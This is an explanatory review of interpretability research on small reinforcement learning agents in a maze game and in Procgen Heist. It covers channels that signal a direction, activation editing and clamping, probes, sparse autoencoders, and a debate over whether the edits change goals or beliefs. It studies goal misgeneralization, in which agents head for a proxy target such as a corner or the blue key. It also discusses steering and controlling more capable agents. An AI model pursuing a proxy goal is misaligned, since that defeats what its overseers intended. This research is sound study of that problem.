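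The target's direction may also matter. In the maze with seed 0, the single-activation edit worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half, and the team thought other mazes seemed similar. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top-left about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right about 14% of the time. Turner had not run the statistics, and added that also subtracting the cheese vector might raise these rates.

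If the gap between these two estimates is real, distance doesn't explain it. Both corners are the same straight-line distance from the top-right corner, and the random procedure that builds the mazes doesn't favour either side, so on average they should also be about equally far from the top-right path. The difference would have to come from the agent, perhaps from a stronger tendency to go up than to go right. Averaging the team's scores for individual squares separately on each side of the diagonal could test this.

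## Channels near the output that signal a direction

The cheese-tracking channels mark a place in the maze, which later layers must convert into a move. In July 2023, Jan Betley looked for the result of that conversion near the network's output. The study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, was a final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. Betley used the tools that Mini's team had built for network 5 to investigate why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

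### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley drew two mazes that were identical except for the position of one wall. The path to the cheese began with a step up in the first maze and a step right in the second. An activation that differs strongly between the two mazes is probably related to the direction of the cheese.

Whether a difference is strong depends on how much the activation normally varies. The study suggests measuring each activation's standard deviation over many random mazes and comparing the difference with it. A difference of 3 is strong if the standard deviation is 0.5, but a difference of 6 is weak if the standard deviation is 10.

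The strongest effect was in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, just before the network flattens its grids into a list. (Each layer numbers its channels separately, so this channel is unrelated to channel 121 at the middle layer.) The network has already set negative values to zero by this point, so Betley could add up the channel's values, regardless of their position in the grid, without any cancelling. The only spatial pattern was that high values appeared around the mouse, rather than around the cheese as in the cheese-tracking channels.

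Rotating both mazes by quarter turns gave eight mazes, and the correct first step was up in two of them. The channel's sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in those two, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

### Where the signal points

Betley then checked the pattern in random 25×25 mazes, 1,000 in distribution and 1,000 out of distribution, with the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. A high sum usually meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the sum was above 30, this was almost certain in distribution, but not out of distribution.

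The next test used only decision squares where the sum was above 30, again with 1,000 mazes of each kind. Betley recorded whether the cheese or the corner lay up from the square, and whether the mouse's most probable route went up. The same test was run on channel 73, which responds to "right" as channel 121 does to "up", but the study gives no sample size for it. The table shows percentages of mazes. "Signalled direction" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

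| | Channel 121, in distribution | Channel 121, out of distribution | Channel 73, in distribution | Channel 73, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the signalled direction, mouse goes there | 99.5 | 34.7 | 98 | 33 |
| Corner in the signalled direction, mouse goes there | 0.2 | 60.4 | 0 | 65 |
| Cheese in the signalled direction, mouse goes elsewhere | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner in the signalled direction, mouse goes elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

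When channel 121 is high, the mouse goes up in 99.7% of mazes in distribution and 95.1% out of distribution. The cheese is up in 99.5% of these mazes in distribution, but in only 39.1% out of distribution. The mouse's response to the signal therefore changes little, although the signal becomes much less reliable as an indicator of the cheese's direction.

In distribution, channel 121 almost perfectly distinguishes the direction of the cheese from the direction of the corner at decision squares, where the two always differ. A channel that always pointed to the corner would be wrong about the cheese at every decision square, so the cheese being near the corner can't explain channel 121's accuracy.

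The results for "up" and "right" are so similar that Betley checked the code three times for a mistake. Trained networks often treat the two directions differently, even though the maze game is symmetric between them. The similarity doesn't support the idea that the top-left is easier to retarget to than the bottom-right because the agent has a stronger tendency to go up than right, but two channels are too little evidence to settle the question.

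Out of distribution, the mouse followed a high value in channel 121 in 99% of the mazes where the corner was up (60.4 of 60.9), but in only 89% of those where the cheese was up (34.7 of 39.1). Channel 73 shows no such gap. Something else in the network sometimes outweighs channel 121, apparently more often in favour of the corner.

The contrast between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution columns is probably somewhat exaggerated, because in-distribution decision squares are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and Betley did not control for this. Comparing mazes with the same distance from the decision square to the cheese would show how much of the contrast remains.

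Both channels also become less likely to signal the way to the cheese as the distance between the cheese and the corner grows, which matches Mini and colleagues' regressions on the agent's behaviour.

### Zeroing channel 121

Some other part of the network could cause both the high value in channel 121 and the move up, so the table doesn't show that the channel makes the mouse go up. To test whether it does, Betley set the whole channel to zero in 1,000 new mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner. The path to the cheese seldom leads up in such mazes, so removing an "up" signal should help the mouse find it. Betley used 15×15 mazes because the agent very rarely reaches cheese in the bottom-right corner of a 25×25 maze.

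Each maze had one full run with the original policy and one with the edited policy:

| | Original found the cheese | Original did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited policy found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited policy did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Both policies found the cheese in 36.6% of mazes, only the original policy did in 3.5%, and only the edited policy did in 15.7%. The edit therefore raised the total success rate from 40.1% to 52.3%. Because the agent samples its moves at random, two runs of the same policy would also sometimes end differently. But chance alone should produce about as many mazes where only the original succeeds as mazes where only the edited policy does, and the latter were more than four times as common.

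The four figures add up to only 98%, and the study does not explain the other 2% of mazes. Even if all of them were losses for the edited policy, its success rate would still be about 10 points higher.

Betley concludes that high values in channel 121 cause the mouse to go up. The experiment shows that the channel affects where the mouse ends up, but it measured how often the mouse found the cheese, not how often it moved up. An edit that weakened the mouse's tendency to head for the corner, or made it wander more, might also have helped it find cheese in the opposite part of the maze. Zeroing channel 73 in the same mazes would be a good control. If that channel carries a useful "right" signal, zeroing it should make the mouse find the cheese less often.

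A more direct test is to raise a channel and see whether the agent makes the corresponding move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) did this with a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. It found four channels, one for each direction, that mark the agent's next move at its current square. Four more channels spread this information across the whole grid, where the final layers can use it. Over 10,000 moves, editing the first group made the agent take a different move that the researchers chose 98.9% of the time, and editing the second group did so 99.7% of the time. Channel 121 resembles the first group because its high values also appear around the agent and correspond to one direction, but nobody has reported the same test on it.

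### Signals that add up

Betley proposes that the network contains many components like channel 121, each of which responds to different features of the image and pushes for a particular move. The last layers combine these pushes. Some components point to the cheese and some to the corner, and the mouse takes whichever direction has the stronger total. In its simplest form, this gives each direction *d* a score

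*S*(*d*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*,*d*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the summed activation of channel *i* and *w*<sub>*i*,*d*</sub> is how strongly that channel pushes for direction *d*. The real dense layers are more complicated, since they give every position in a channel its own weight and pass the results through a further layer.

Suppose the corner is up and the cheese is to the right. If the "up" channels contribute 50 in total and the "right" channels 40, the mouse goes up. Zeroing an "up" channel that contributes 30 leaves 20 against 40, so the mouse turns towards the cheese. If the "right" channels had contributed only 10, the mouse would still have gone up after the same edit. This could explain why zeroing channel 121 changed the outcome in some mazes but not in many others.

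Many channels near the output seem to signal a direction. Betley lists the ten with the largest effects in the original pair of mazes and their rotations, which together cover all four directions. Some channels respond to two directions. Channel 21, for example, had sums between 22.8 and 34.5 in four of the eight mazes and at most 0.8 in the other four, which suggested "down or left". Only the interpretations of channels 121 and 73 have been confirmed in random mazes, so the other eight are provisional.

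Zeroing the sixteen most important channels together changed the vector field a great deal, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese in the maze shown. Betley took this as a sign that the information is spread over many channels. However, zeroing is a poor test, as the study acknowledges, because some of the channels are never close to zero. Channel 7 in this layer varies between about 20 and 55, so replacing its values with ones from other mazes would be a fairer test.

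The proposal also leaves open where the network chooses between cheese and corner. If the last layers choose between strong competing signals, a high value in one channel should often override a high value in another. Yet a high value in channel 121 predicts the mouse's move 95% of the time, even out of distribution. The network may therefore make most of the choice in earlier layers, with channel 121 mainly passing on the result. Comparing the sums of channels 121 and 73 at the same decision squares would help distinguish these possibilities, because competition in the last layers requires both to be high at once.

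The results fit shard theory only loosely. A reader of the study remarked that its picture of competing pushes was essentially that theory, and Betley, who had not had it in mind while writing, agreed. But channel 121 leads the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so it isn't specific to either goal. If the network has separate circuits for the two goals, they must lie earlier, before their signals meet in the same channel.

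### Why the signals point to the corner

On this account, explaining the agent's goal misgeneralization means explaining why its direction channels become active on the path to the corner. Betley did not find out why they do. Seven convolutional layers separate the middle layer, where some channels show the cheese's position, from the layer that contains channel 121. Between these layers, the network must combine the cheese's position with the positions of the walls and the mouse to compute a direction.

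Betley offers what the study calls a wild guess about how this came about. The agent may have first learned to go to the top-right corner, because this often led to the cheese, and then gradually learned to go to the cheese itself. Training stopped once the agent succeeded every time, before the old goal had disappeared.

Training continues after the agent starts to succeed, so the guess needs a small correction. The old goal could still survive, because an agent that already finds the cheese almost every time would gain little reward by losing that goal.

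Early preferences persisted in Brown and Young's experiments, which makes this more plausible. They also found that when two successive targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the second target's new features much less. If the maze agent learned "top-right" first, that might similarly have held back its learning of "cheese". However, Brown and Young changed the rewarded target between two stages, while the maze agent had the same reward throughout. Saving copies of a network during training and testing each one in mazes with the cheese away from the top-right would show whether corner-seeking comes first.

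### Regularities in the mazes

Betley noticed that the maze generator randomizes only about half of the squares. Counting from zero, a square is always open if both its coordinates are even and always a wall if both are odd. In a 25×25 maze, this fixes 13² + 12² = 313 of the 625 squares.

The remaining squares also depend on one another. If (1, 0) and (2, 1) are walls, then (3, 0) has to be open, because otherwise the mouse could never reach (2, 0). On an open square with one odd coordinate, the mouse can move only back and forth along a single line, so all forks are on squares where both coordinates are even.

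Betley wondered whether the network uses separate circuits for different kinds of square, and whether a clear "go up" channel would exist if the mazes were less regular. Testing channel 121 separately at forks and in corridors could answer the first question. Answering the second would require training a new agent on mazes from a different generator.

### Trim and Grayston's saliency maps

Trim and Grayston studied a maze network starting from its input image. They gave the network individual mazes, recorded its action probabilities, and drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. They did not edit any activations or examine the last convolutional layer.

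In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To test whether it had a fixed habit of going up, Trim and Grayston built a maze where it could go up or left, and going left brought it closer to its goal. It went left with a probability of 96%. This counts against such a habit and fits direction signals that depend on the maze's layout.

With the cheese in the bottom-left, the agent moved right with a probability of 69%. The saliency map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top-right, but only faintly highlighted the cheese. Trim and Grayston considered whether the agent might treat the top-right corner as a subgoal to visit on the way to the cheese. They tested this by putting the mouse in that corner, where it should have headed for the cheese if the corner were a subgoal. Instead, it moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards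 the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%.

These results are consistent with Betley's account, but each comes from a single maze, so they can't show how often the agent behaves this way. The saliency maps are also hard to interpret here. In another maze, the mouse moved away from the cheese, and the paper describes the saliency around the cheese as high in one sentence and minimal in a later one. Even a clear highlight would show only that the cheese affected the output, not whether it made a move towards the cheese more or less likely.

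Trim and Grayston also saw what might be the start of the direction signals in the network's second convolutional layer. When they grouped positions with similar activations, one group seemed to extend from the mouse along a path to the right, and another along a path going up. They compared this to flood fill, an algorithm that starts at one square and spreads step by step to every square it can reach, but they called the pattern fuzzy and said it needed further study. Each activation in this layer depends on a patch of the image only a few maze squares wide, so it could at most show which way is open right next to the mouse.

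A version of the two-maze comparison could trace where the longer routes appear. If the mazes differ only in one wall far from the mouse, the activations around the mouse must be identical in the early layers. The first layer where those activations differ would be the earliest at which the distant wall could influence a direction signal near the mouse.

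## The Procgen Heist agent, which has several targets

The maze agent has only one object to fetch, so its network doesn't have to represent which target comes next. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, wrote a thesis on an agent with several targets and published a summary in 2026, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. The student is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on Manifund, a website for funding research, describes a Cape Town master's project with Shock on interpreting reinforcement learning agents.

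### The game and the network

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent walks through a maze to a gem. Up to three coloured locks block the way, and each opens only with the key of its colour. The order is always the same, so in the hardest levels the agent has to collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, and finally the gem. The easiest levels have no keys or locks.

The network is a reduced version of IMPALA, modelled on the one in *Understanding RL Vision*, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. The author chose it because there was less to analyse. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps, four times as many as the maze agent. It used an unlimited supply of levels because the small network did not learn a successful policy from the usual few hundred. Its average reward reached 9.99. This section refers to the convolutional layers conv1a, conv2a, conv3a and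 conv4a, in order from the image, and the dense layers fc1, fc2 and fc3 that follow them.

To see which target the agent prefers, the author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one target in each of its four arms, shuffling the targets between runs. The agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem.

This seems similar to the maze agent's habit of going to the corner. In training, a visible blue key presumably always belonged to a lock the agent had to open. Fetching keys to open locks would then have earned the same reward as fetching them whenever they were present. The two behaviors would differ only in a maze with keys but no locks.

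### The same channels respond to every target

The author first asked whether each target has its own channels, as the cheese seemed to have in the maze agent. The agent started at the base of a T-shaped maze and walked once to a target at the end of one arm. For each step, the author made four versions of the image, identical except that the object at the end of the arm was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. Averaging each channel over all its positions at each step gave four curves per channel, one for each target.

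In the channels where the choice of target made the most difference, the four curves had nearly the same shape but lay at different heights. The correlation between the curves for different targets averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The author concludes that the targets share channels in these layers instead of having separate ones, and that the level of activation differs with the target.

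The correlation ignores any constant gap between the two curves, so it can miss information about the target. Suppose a channel averages 1, 3 and 2 over three steps when the target is the blue key, and 5, 7 and 6 when it is the green key. The correlation is exactly 1 because the curves rise and fall together, even though the constant gap of 4 contains all the information about the target.

So the high correlations are weaker evidence of shared channels than they seem. The agent takes the same path past the same walls in all four versions, so anything its movement contributes to a channel appears in all four curves. A channel that responded only to the blue key would also give parallel curves, but three would coincide and only the blue one would be at a different height. Single channels with curves at four different heights are better evidence of sharing. The author's plots show such channels,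 but they are the ones with the largest differences between targets. A count of how many channels separate all four targets would be more informative.

Averaging over positions also makes it harder to find the kind of channel that Turner and Grietzer found. In the maze agent's channel 55, cheese raises the activation at one of 256 positions by about 0.8, which raises the channel's average by only 0.003. The grids in the later Heist layers are probably smaller, which would reduce the problem, but the measure still favours channels in which the target changes activations over a large area.

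The first layer, conv1a, does have dedicated detectors. Five channels each identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, another five identify the red key and three identify the gem. The sharing therefore seems to arise after this layer.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation encodes the target, then shifting the level should change the target. The author tested this with about the simplest edit possible, replacing a layer's activations *A* with

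*A*′ = *A* + *c*,

where the same number *c* goes to every position of every channel. The author swept *c* over a range of values in the cross maze and recorded which target the agent took.

| Layer | Offset *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem 12.2% |

The agent could still navigate the maze under most offsets, but it more often collected nothing at extreme ones. The gem was hardest to select late in the network. Its highest selection rate was 3% in conv4a, 12% in conv2a and 50% in conv1a. The author suggests that editing conv1a bypasses the learned order because the network has not yet combined information about the different targets.

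A uniform offset adds the same number at every position, so it can't direct the agent to a particular arm. The targets also changed arms between runs, so the switch from blue to green must depend on the key rather than its location. The edits in the maze agent were different, because a high value in a cheese-tracking channel marks a location.

The author also tried difference vectors like those of Mini and colleagues to steer the agent towards or away from a given target. They worked much less well than the offset, although the write-up gives no figures. The shuffling may be part of the reason. The cheese vector transferred to another maze only when the cheese was in nearly the same place, and a vector computed with the green key in the left arm would presumably be wrong once the key was in the right arm. The failure would therefore be expected from the maze results if the author used one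 vector across many arrangements, but it would be a real difference between the two agents if the author computed a fresh vector for each arrangement.

The offset percentages in the table are the best values from a sweep. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, so a second batch of runs at the chosen offset would give a fairer figure. The sign of the offset needed for a given target can also differ between layers. The red key needs a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a. The author calls the method somewhat unprincipled because it is hard to know in advance which value will select which target.

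### Negative activations and spatial gating

To find out why the level matters, the author tracked the channels through whole episodes. In the six channels that varied most, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected something. For example, channel 18 of conv4a averaged −12.6 at the start of one episode and −0.8 near the end.

The maps of single channels showed where the change came from. Strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, following the shape of the corridors. When the agent collected a key, the values around it rose from strongly negative to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

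Early in a level, many targets remain and the activations are very negative overall. Adding a constant offset may work because it makes them resemble the activations of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The size of the offset is about right for this. Channel 18 rose by 11.8 over the episode, so if its three keys contributed equally, each accounted for about 4 of that rise, not far from the +4.8 that selected the green key.

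The explanation fails after that first step. A larger positive offset should imitate the stage at which the red key is next, and a still larger one the stage with only the gem left. But in conv4a the red key peaked at a negative offset, and the gem never got beyond 3%. The author is unsure why a negative offset selects the red key and mentions a possible wraparound effect. It is at least as likely that large offsets in either direction disturb the later layers in ways unrelated to the stage of the game.

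A more direct test clamped the activations in chosen regions to zero without changing the maze. With three arms of the cross clamped, the agent went to the green key in the fourth arm instead of the blue key, though it could still have walked into any arm. It went to the unclamped region in 100% of the cross-maze tests.

The author then shuffled the targets to check whether the edit acted on places or on particular objects. The agent avoided a clamped arm whichever target was in it. By removing channels from the edit one at a time and keeping each removal that did no harm, the author found that 13 of the 32 channels were enough for 100% avoidance. Removing one more could lower the rate by up to 25%. Other sets of channels may also work, and the remaining 19 may carry some of the same information.

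The clamping result is the strongest in the thesis. Zero is an ordinary value for these channels, close to the level a region reaches without any edit once the agent has emptied it. Clamping also worked every time, while none of the offsets did.

The write-up describes negative values both as marking regions worth visiting and as suppressing future targets, with the suppression lifting as the agent completes each stage. The clamping result fits only the first description. If negative values suppressed targets, removing them should have led the agent into the clamped arms, but it stayed out of them.

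A simpler explanation is that setting a whole region to zero erases everything those channels contain about it, including any sign of the key. The agent may then avoid the arm because the later layers receive no sign that anything is there, much as subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese. Shuffling the targets doesn't rule this out, since hiding would work on any of them. The two explanations may not be very different. If the network receives only the current image, as the maze agent does, an arm that the agent has already emptied looks much the same as one that never held anything.

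It is also unclear whether the negative values themselves affect the agent's behaviour. Networks of this type usually set negative numbers to zero before the next layer uses them. If this network does so directly after conv4a, then −12.6 and 0 have the same effect on later layers, and clamping could change behaviour only by erasing positive values in the region. The signal would then resemble the maze agent's, where positive values mark the cheese and the pattern of negative ones seems to matter little. Clamping the negative and positive values separately would settle this.

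### Which target, and which direction

The thesis also used linear probes, which are classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. One set predicted the agent's current target, and another predicted its direction of movement.

| Accuracy (%) for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
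| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The author takes this to mean that the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers then turn it into a move. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target while leaving the agent able to walk to it.

The probes' accuracy for the target falls from 99.3% at conv3a to 76.8% at fc2, which fits the account. Their accuracy for the direction rises much less. It drops after conv3a, then peaks at 67.3% at fc2, less than four points above where it started. Even at fc2, the probes predict the target more accurately than the direction. The stages overlap a good deal, at least as far as these probes can show.

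The results for the first and last layers in the table are odd. In conv1a, the probe for the whole layer did worse than chance, although single channels in that layer identify some of the targets with over 90% accuracy. The probe could have used those channels and ignored the rest, so its low accuracy probably reflects trouble in fitting it, or a difference between detecting an object and identifying it as the current target. At fc3, accuracy for direction falls back to chance. The author attributes this to compression into the final action probabilities and the reward estimate. But one would expect action probabilities to contain information about the next move, so the result needs another explanation, such as a probe that failed or a layer that feeds only the reward estimate.

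The 99.3% score also may not mean that the layer represents the agent's choice of target. In an ordinary level, the keys still in the image determine the current target, so if the blue key is there, it comes next. A probe could score almost perfectly by detecting the remaining keys, even if the network had made no choice between them. In the cross maze, the agent sometimes goes for another target while the blue key is still present. Probes trained on ordinary levels and tested on those runs would show whether the layer represents the agent's choice or just the contents of the maze. By contrast, linear probes for the goal did no better than the baseline in another small agent, studied in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*.

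### What sparse autoencoders added

A channel that responds to all four targets might still be a mixture of four separate signals that share the channel to save space. One way to look for such mixtures is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once. If the Heist channels were mixtures, one might expect the autoencoder to find separate features for the blue key, the green key and so on.

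The author trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. The autoencoders reproduced the activations almost perfectly. When their reconstructions replaced the originals, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the features, much like the channels, responded to several targets at different levels, and the author found no additional structure in them.

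To compare the two, the author set single channels, and then single features, to a range of values at one position in a maze with a target at the end of each arm. In both cases, the same unit could send the agent to different targets depending on its value. Most of the successful values were beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the unit normally produces, so the author treats these edits as probes of how the weights are arranged and relies on the clamping test for causal evidence.

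The author takes the autoencoder result as confirmation that the sharing is real. It is some evidence for that, but an autoencoder with four features per channel can also reconstruct a layer almost perfectly by copying its channels, unless the pressure to keep features inactive is strong enough to prevent it. These autoencoders also treated each position separately, so they could not have found a feature for a pattern that covers a whole region, such as the negative areas in channel 18.

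The result agrees with Cammarata's argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, based on image and language models, that a network's own units are mostly understandable without first using a second model to untangle them. In Heist, the most informative method was plotting the averages of the original channels over an episode, which needed no second model.

### What this does to the maze findings

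The most interpretable result from the maze agent, a group of channels that each track one kind of object, did not reappear in the later layers of the Heist agent. The author suggests that a network with several targets develops a different strategy and reuses its channels. That may be right, but the networks also differ in other ways. The Heist network has a third as many convolutional layers, it trained for longer on unlimited levels, and its conv4a layer appears to have 32 channels, compared with 128 in the maze agent's middle layer. A network with fewer channels is under more pressure to reuse them, regardless of how many targets it has.

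The full fifteen-layer network can reportedly also learn Heist. Repeating the first experiment on that network and training the five-layer network on the maze game would separate the effect of network size from the effect of having several targets.

The two agents may also be more alike than they seem. Channel 55 could respond to cheese in particular, or to whatever the agent should fetch next, like a channel that four targets share. Nobody could have observed the difference in the maze game, because cheese is its only target.

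Some of the maze results did carry over to the Heist agent. Channels in both networks contain a rough map of the maze, and editing one region of the map changes where the agent goes without destroying its ability to navigate. Difference vectors transferred poorly, so the success of the cheese vector does not reliably predict which edits will work on another agent, even one trained on a game from the same family.

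The author is cautious about generalizing from the Heist results because they come from one game, one small architecture, and mostly a single saved copy of the network. Spatial gating also appeared in copies from other points in training, but the roles of individual channels changed, so details like the identity of the 13 channels may hold only for that copy. The offsets and single-position edits push activations outside their normal range, and the author acknowledges that they may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one the unedited network uses to pick a target.

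## Was a goal changed, or a belief about where the cheese is?

A reader commenting on Mini and colleagues' first post asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might only record where the cheese is. If so, raising a value in the channel would give the later layers false information about the cheese's location. The agent would then go to the marked square for the same reason it goes to real cheese, and its goal would be unchanged.

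A belief here means information about the maze that the network computes and its later layers act on. In the post, the team wrote that they had modified the network's "runtime goals", but also that the channels work "basically by passing messages about where the cheese is", which is very close to saying that the edits changed a belief.

Before the results came out, one reader who answered Turner's questionnaire gave about a 12% chance that researchers could change the agent's goal without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. The estimate excluded edits that only changed where the network perceives the cheese.

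### The team's replies

Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation", Turner means the part of the network's computation that "locally attracts the agent to a target portion of the maze", where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so editing it changes the motivation. Turner added that every motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivations, and that people will find this strange the first few times they see it.

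Turner is right that a goal in a network has to consist of ordinary arithmetic. But Turner's definition covers almost everything between the cheese's pixels and the mouse's move, including any early filter that detects the cheese's colour. Moving the cheese in the image would also change what these parts compute, and nobody would say that this gave the mouse a new goal. Under this definition, any edit that redirects the agent through these parts changes its motivation, so the experiments can't count against the claim.

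*Maze-solving agents*, Turner's post about the top-right vector, gives an analogy with the same ambiguity. Suppose someone's brain activity is recorded while they watch television and smell a donut, and again while they watch television without the smell. Turner suggests that adding the difference to their brain activity later, at work, would make them want donuts. It might also make them seem to smell a donut, and then want one because of the smell. In a footnote, Turner takes "wants X" to mean "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X", and finds this a reasonable description of what the top-right vector does, though open to revision.

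Grietzer gave a different reply, which depends more on evidence. In this view, each channel, such as 42 or 88, is a "perceptual gate" to its own computation, and each computation encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Grietzer accepted that the channels carry information about the cheese, but added that it is already divided up according to how the network will use it.

The main evidence for Grietzer's view is that editing channel 42 has a narrower effect than editing the other channels. If the later layers first combined all eleven channels into one estimate of the cheese's location, editing channel 42 should have a similar effect to editing the others, though perhaps a weaker one. The difference is therefore some evidence against a single shared belief, but it comes from looking at a few mazes.

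### Control of more capable agents

The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simple parts and that changing the agent's belief about the cheese redirects it, but still objected that this kind of edit won't scale. In the maze, the one obvious consequence of a false cheese location is that the mouse may go there. A smart enough agent that makes complicated plans has no such reliable link between its beliefs and the general kind of thing it does.

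In one of the reader's examples, someone wants an agent to put red balls in a blue basket. To get this by editing the agent's beliefs, they would have to find false beliefs that would lead it to do so given its existing goals. The reader thought that other parts of an agent might allow more reliable control, and would call those parts its values. A utility function is the classic example, though reinforcement learning agents may not have one.

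The maze agent is also unusually easy to mislead. It has no memory, and the researchers repeat the edit at every step, so it can't learn from reaching a square and finding no cheese. An agent that could remember this might stop relying on the false signal.

Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give scalable control. Turner also doubted that it would be practical to "retarget the search" in an artificial general intelligence, which means finding the process it uses to search for plans and directing that process toward a different goal. Turner was more interested in how training builds motivations, because understanding this could help people design training that produces the goals they want.

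Another reader, commenting on the top-right vector, had looked into retargeting a search but gave up because edits to models were finicky and broke their internal computations. The reader was surprised that the maze network still worked after being edited and considered returning to the idea.

### Which results separate the two readings

The two readings are easier to compare with a rule for when an edit needs no change of goal to explain it. Let *f* be the network up to the middle layer and *g* the rest, and suppose an edit replaces *f*(*x*) with other activations *h*. If

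*g*(*h*) = *g*(*f*(*x*′))

for some other image *x*′, the edited agent does what the unedited agent would do if it saw *x*′. A false belief about the maze is then enough to explain its behaviour.

Each of the team's successful edits corresponds at least roughly to a change in the maze. Subtracting the cheese vector corresponds to erasing the cheese, adding the top-right vector to opening a corridor, and raising a value in channel 55 to placing cheese on the target square. Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector did little, and these edits have no obvious counterpart in the maze.

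This is not conclusive, because a mouse that sees the cheese but no longer wants it would behave like one that can't see it. In seeds 0 and 12, the edited agent behaved like an agent in a maze without cheese, which fits both readings. The team was inconsistent about this result. The first post says that subtracting the vector does not make the agent act as if it can't see the cheese, while a heading in Mini and colleagues' paper says that it "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location".

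A cheese vector taken from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. This is strong evidence against a general loss of desire for cheese, which should make the agent ignore cheese anywhere. A direct test would be to draw two pieces of cheese in one image and subtract the vector for only one of them. An agent that couldn't see that piece should still go for the other, at least where it normally would, while an agent that no longer wanted cheese should ignore both.

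**Adding the cheese vector.** If the vector controlled how much the agent wants cheese, adding it should increase cheese-seeking. Adding it didn't do so in network 5, but this is weaker evidence because the desire could already have been at its maximum. The increase Turner saw in one maze with network 6 fits either a changed goal or a changed belief.

When the team copied in activations of the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right, the mouse usually went to the top-right, much as it often ignores real cheese in the bottom-right. This is what one would expect if the edit created a false belief about where the cheese is. If the edit had instead given the mouse a new goal of reaching the square where the copied activations placed the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to ignore the same squares where it ignores real cheese.

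It also fits Grietzer's account, in which the channels feed computations that steer the mouse toward cheese only under certain conditions. Distant targets might also fail because the edit is too weak or the network is bad at finding long routes. The team scored every square both with real cheese on it and with an edit marking it. They could use these scores to check whether cheese and edits succeed on the same squares, after accounting for where the unedited mouse goes anyway, but they do not report this comparison.

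**Making a corner vector by changing walls.** The two mazes behind the top-right vector differ only in their walls, so the vector starts out as information about walls. A reader of Turner's post showed how this could send the agent to the corner without changing its values. Suppose the agent values a square at

*x* + *y* + 10 × [found cheese],

where *x* and *y* are the square's coordinates and the bracket is 1 if the cheese is there and 0 otherwise. If the highest *x* + *y* it can reach is 44, and the cheese is on a square where *x* + *y* is 37, the cheese is worth 47 and the agent goes to it. If the vector then makes a square with *x* + *y* = 48 seem reachable, the agent goes there instead, with the same utility function as before.

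The reader called this formula very over-simplified, and it does fail in seed 0, where the unedited mouse settles in a dead end well below the top-right. An agent with this utility function would never do that, because every cell in a maze is reachable. The general explanation could still be right with a different utility function.

The best evidence on whether the top-right vector changed a goal or a belief comes from transferring it from a small maze to a large one. The vector from seed 1 sent the mouse to the middle of seed 60's maze. A stronger desire for the top-right should have sent it to the top-right, whereas false information about a corridor near the middle of the image would lead it to the middle. The result in seed 28, where a vector from seed 0 seemed to push the mouse up and then right, is harder to attribute to either a changed goal or a changed belief.

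Another reader suggested that the top-right vector might affect which circuits the network uses or how much weight it gives different rules of thumb. The vector would then be neither a belief about the maze nor a goal. This would explain why it transfers between mazes, since such a weight needn't encode the position of any wall. But subtracting the vector should then reduce that weight, and in practice it has almost no effect.

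These results are good evidence against the idea that the vectors strengthen or weaken a general desire for cheese or for the corner. They don't settle the disagreement between the first reader and Turner, because Turner counts the belief as part of the motivation. *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 post about detecting an AI's objectives, offers a useful middle position. It defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to a target outcome. In complex environments, this criterion will probably need information about the current situation, and the post gives the cheese's location as an example. By this definition, the edits change one part of the agent's objective, the information about where the cheese is, but don't change the target outcome of reaching cheese.

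The disagreement over terms extends beyond the maze agent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They propose combining behavioural tests with analysis of internal representations, and try this on a language model that navigates a grid.

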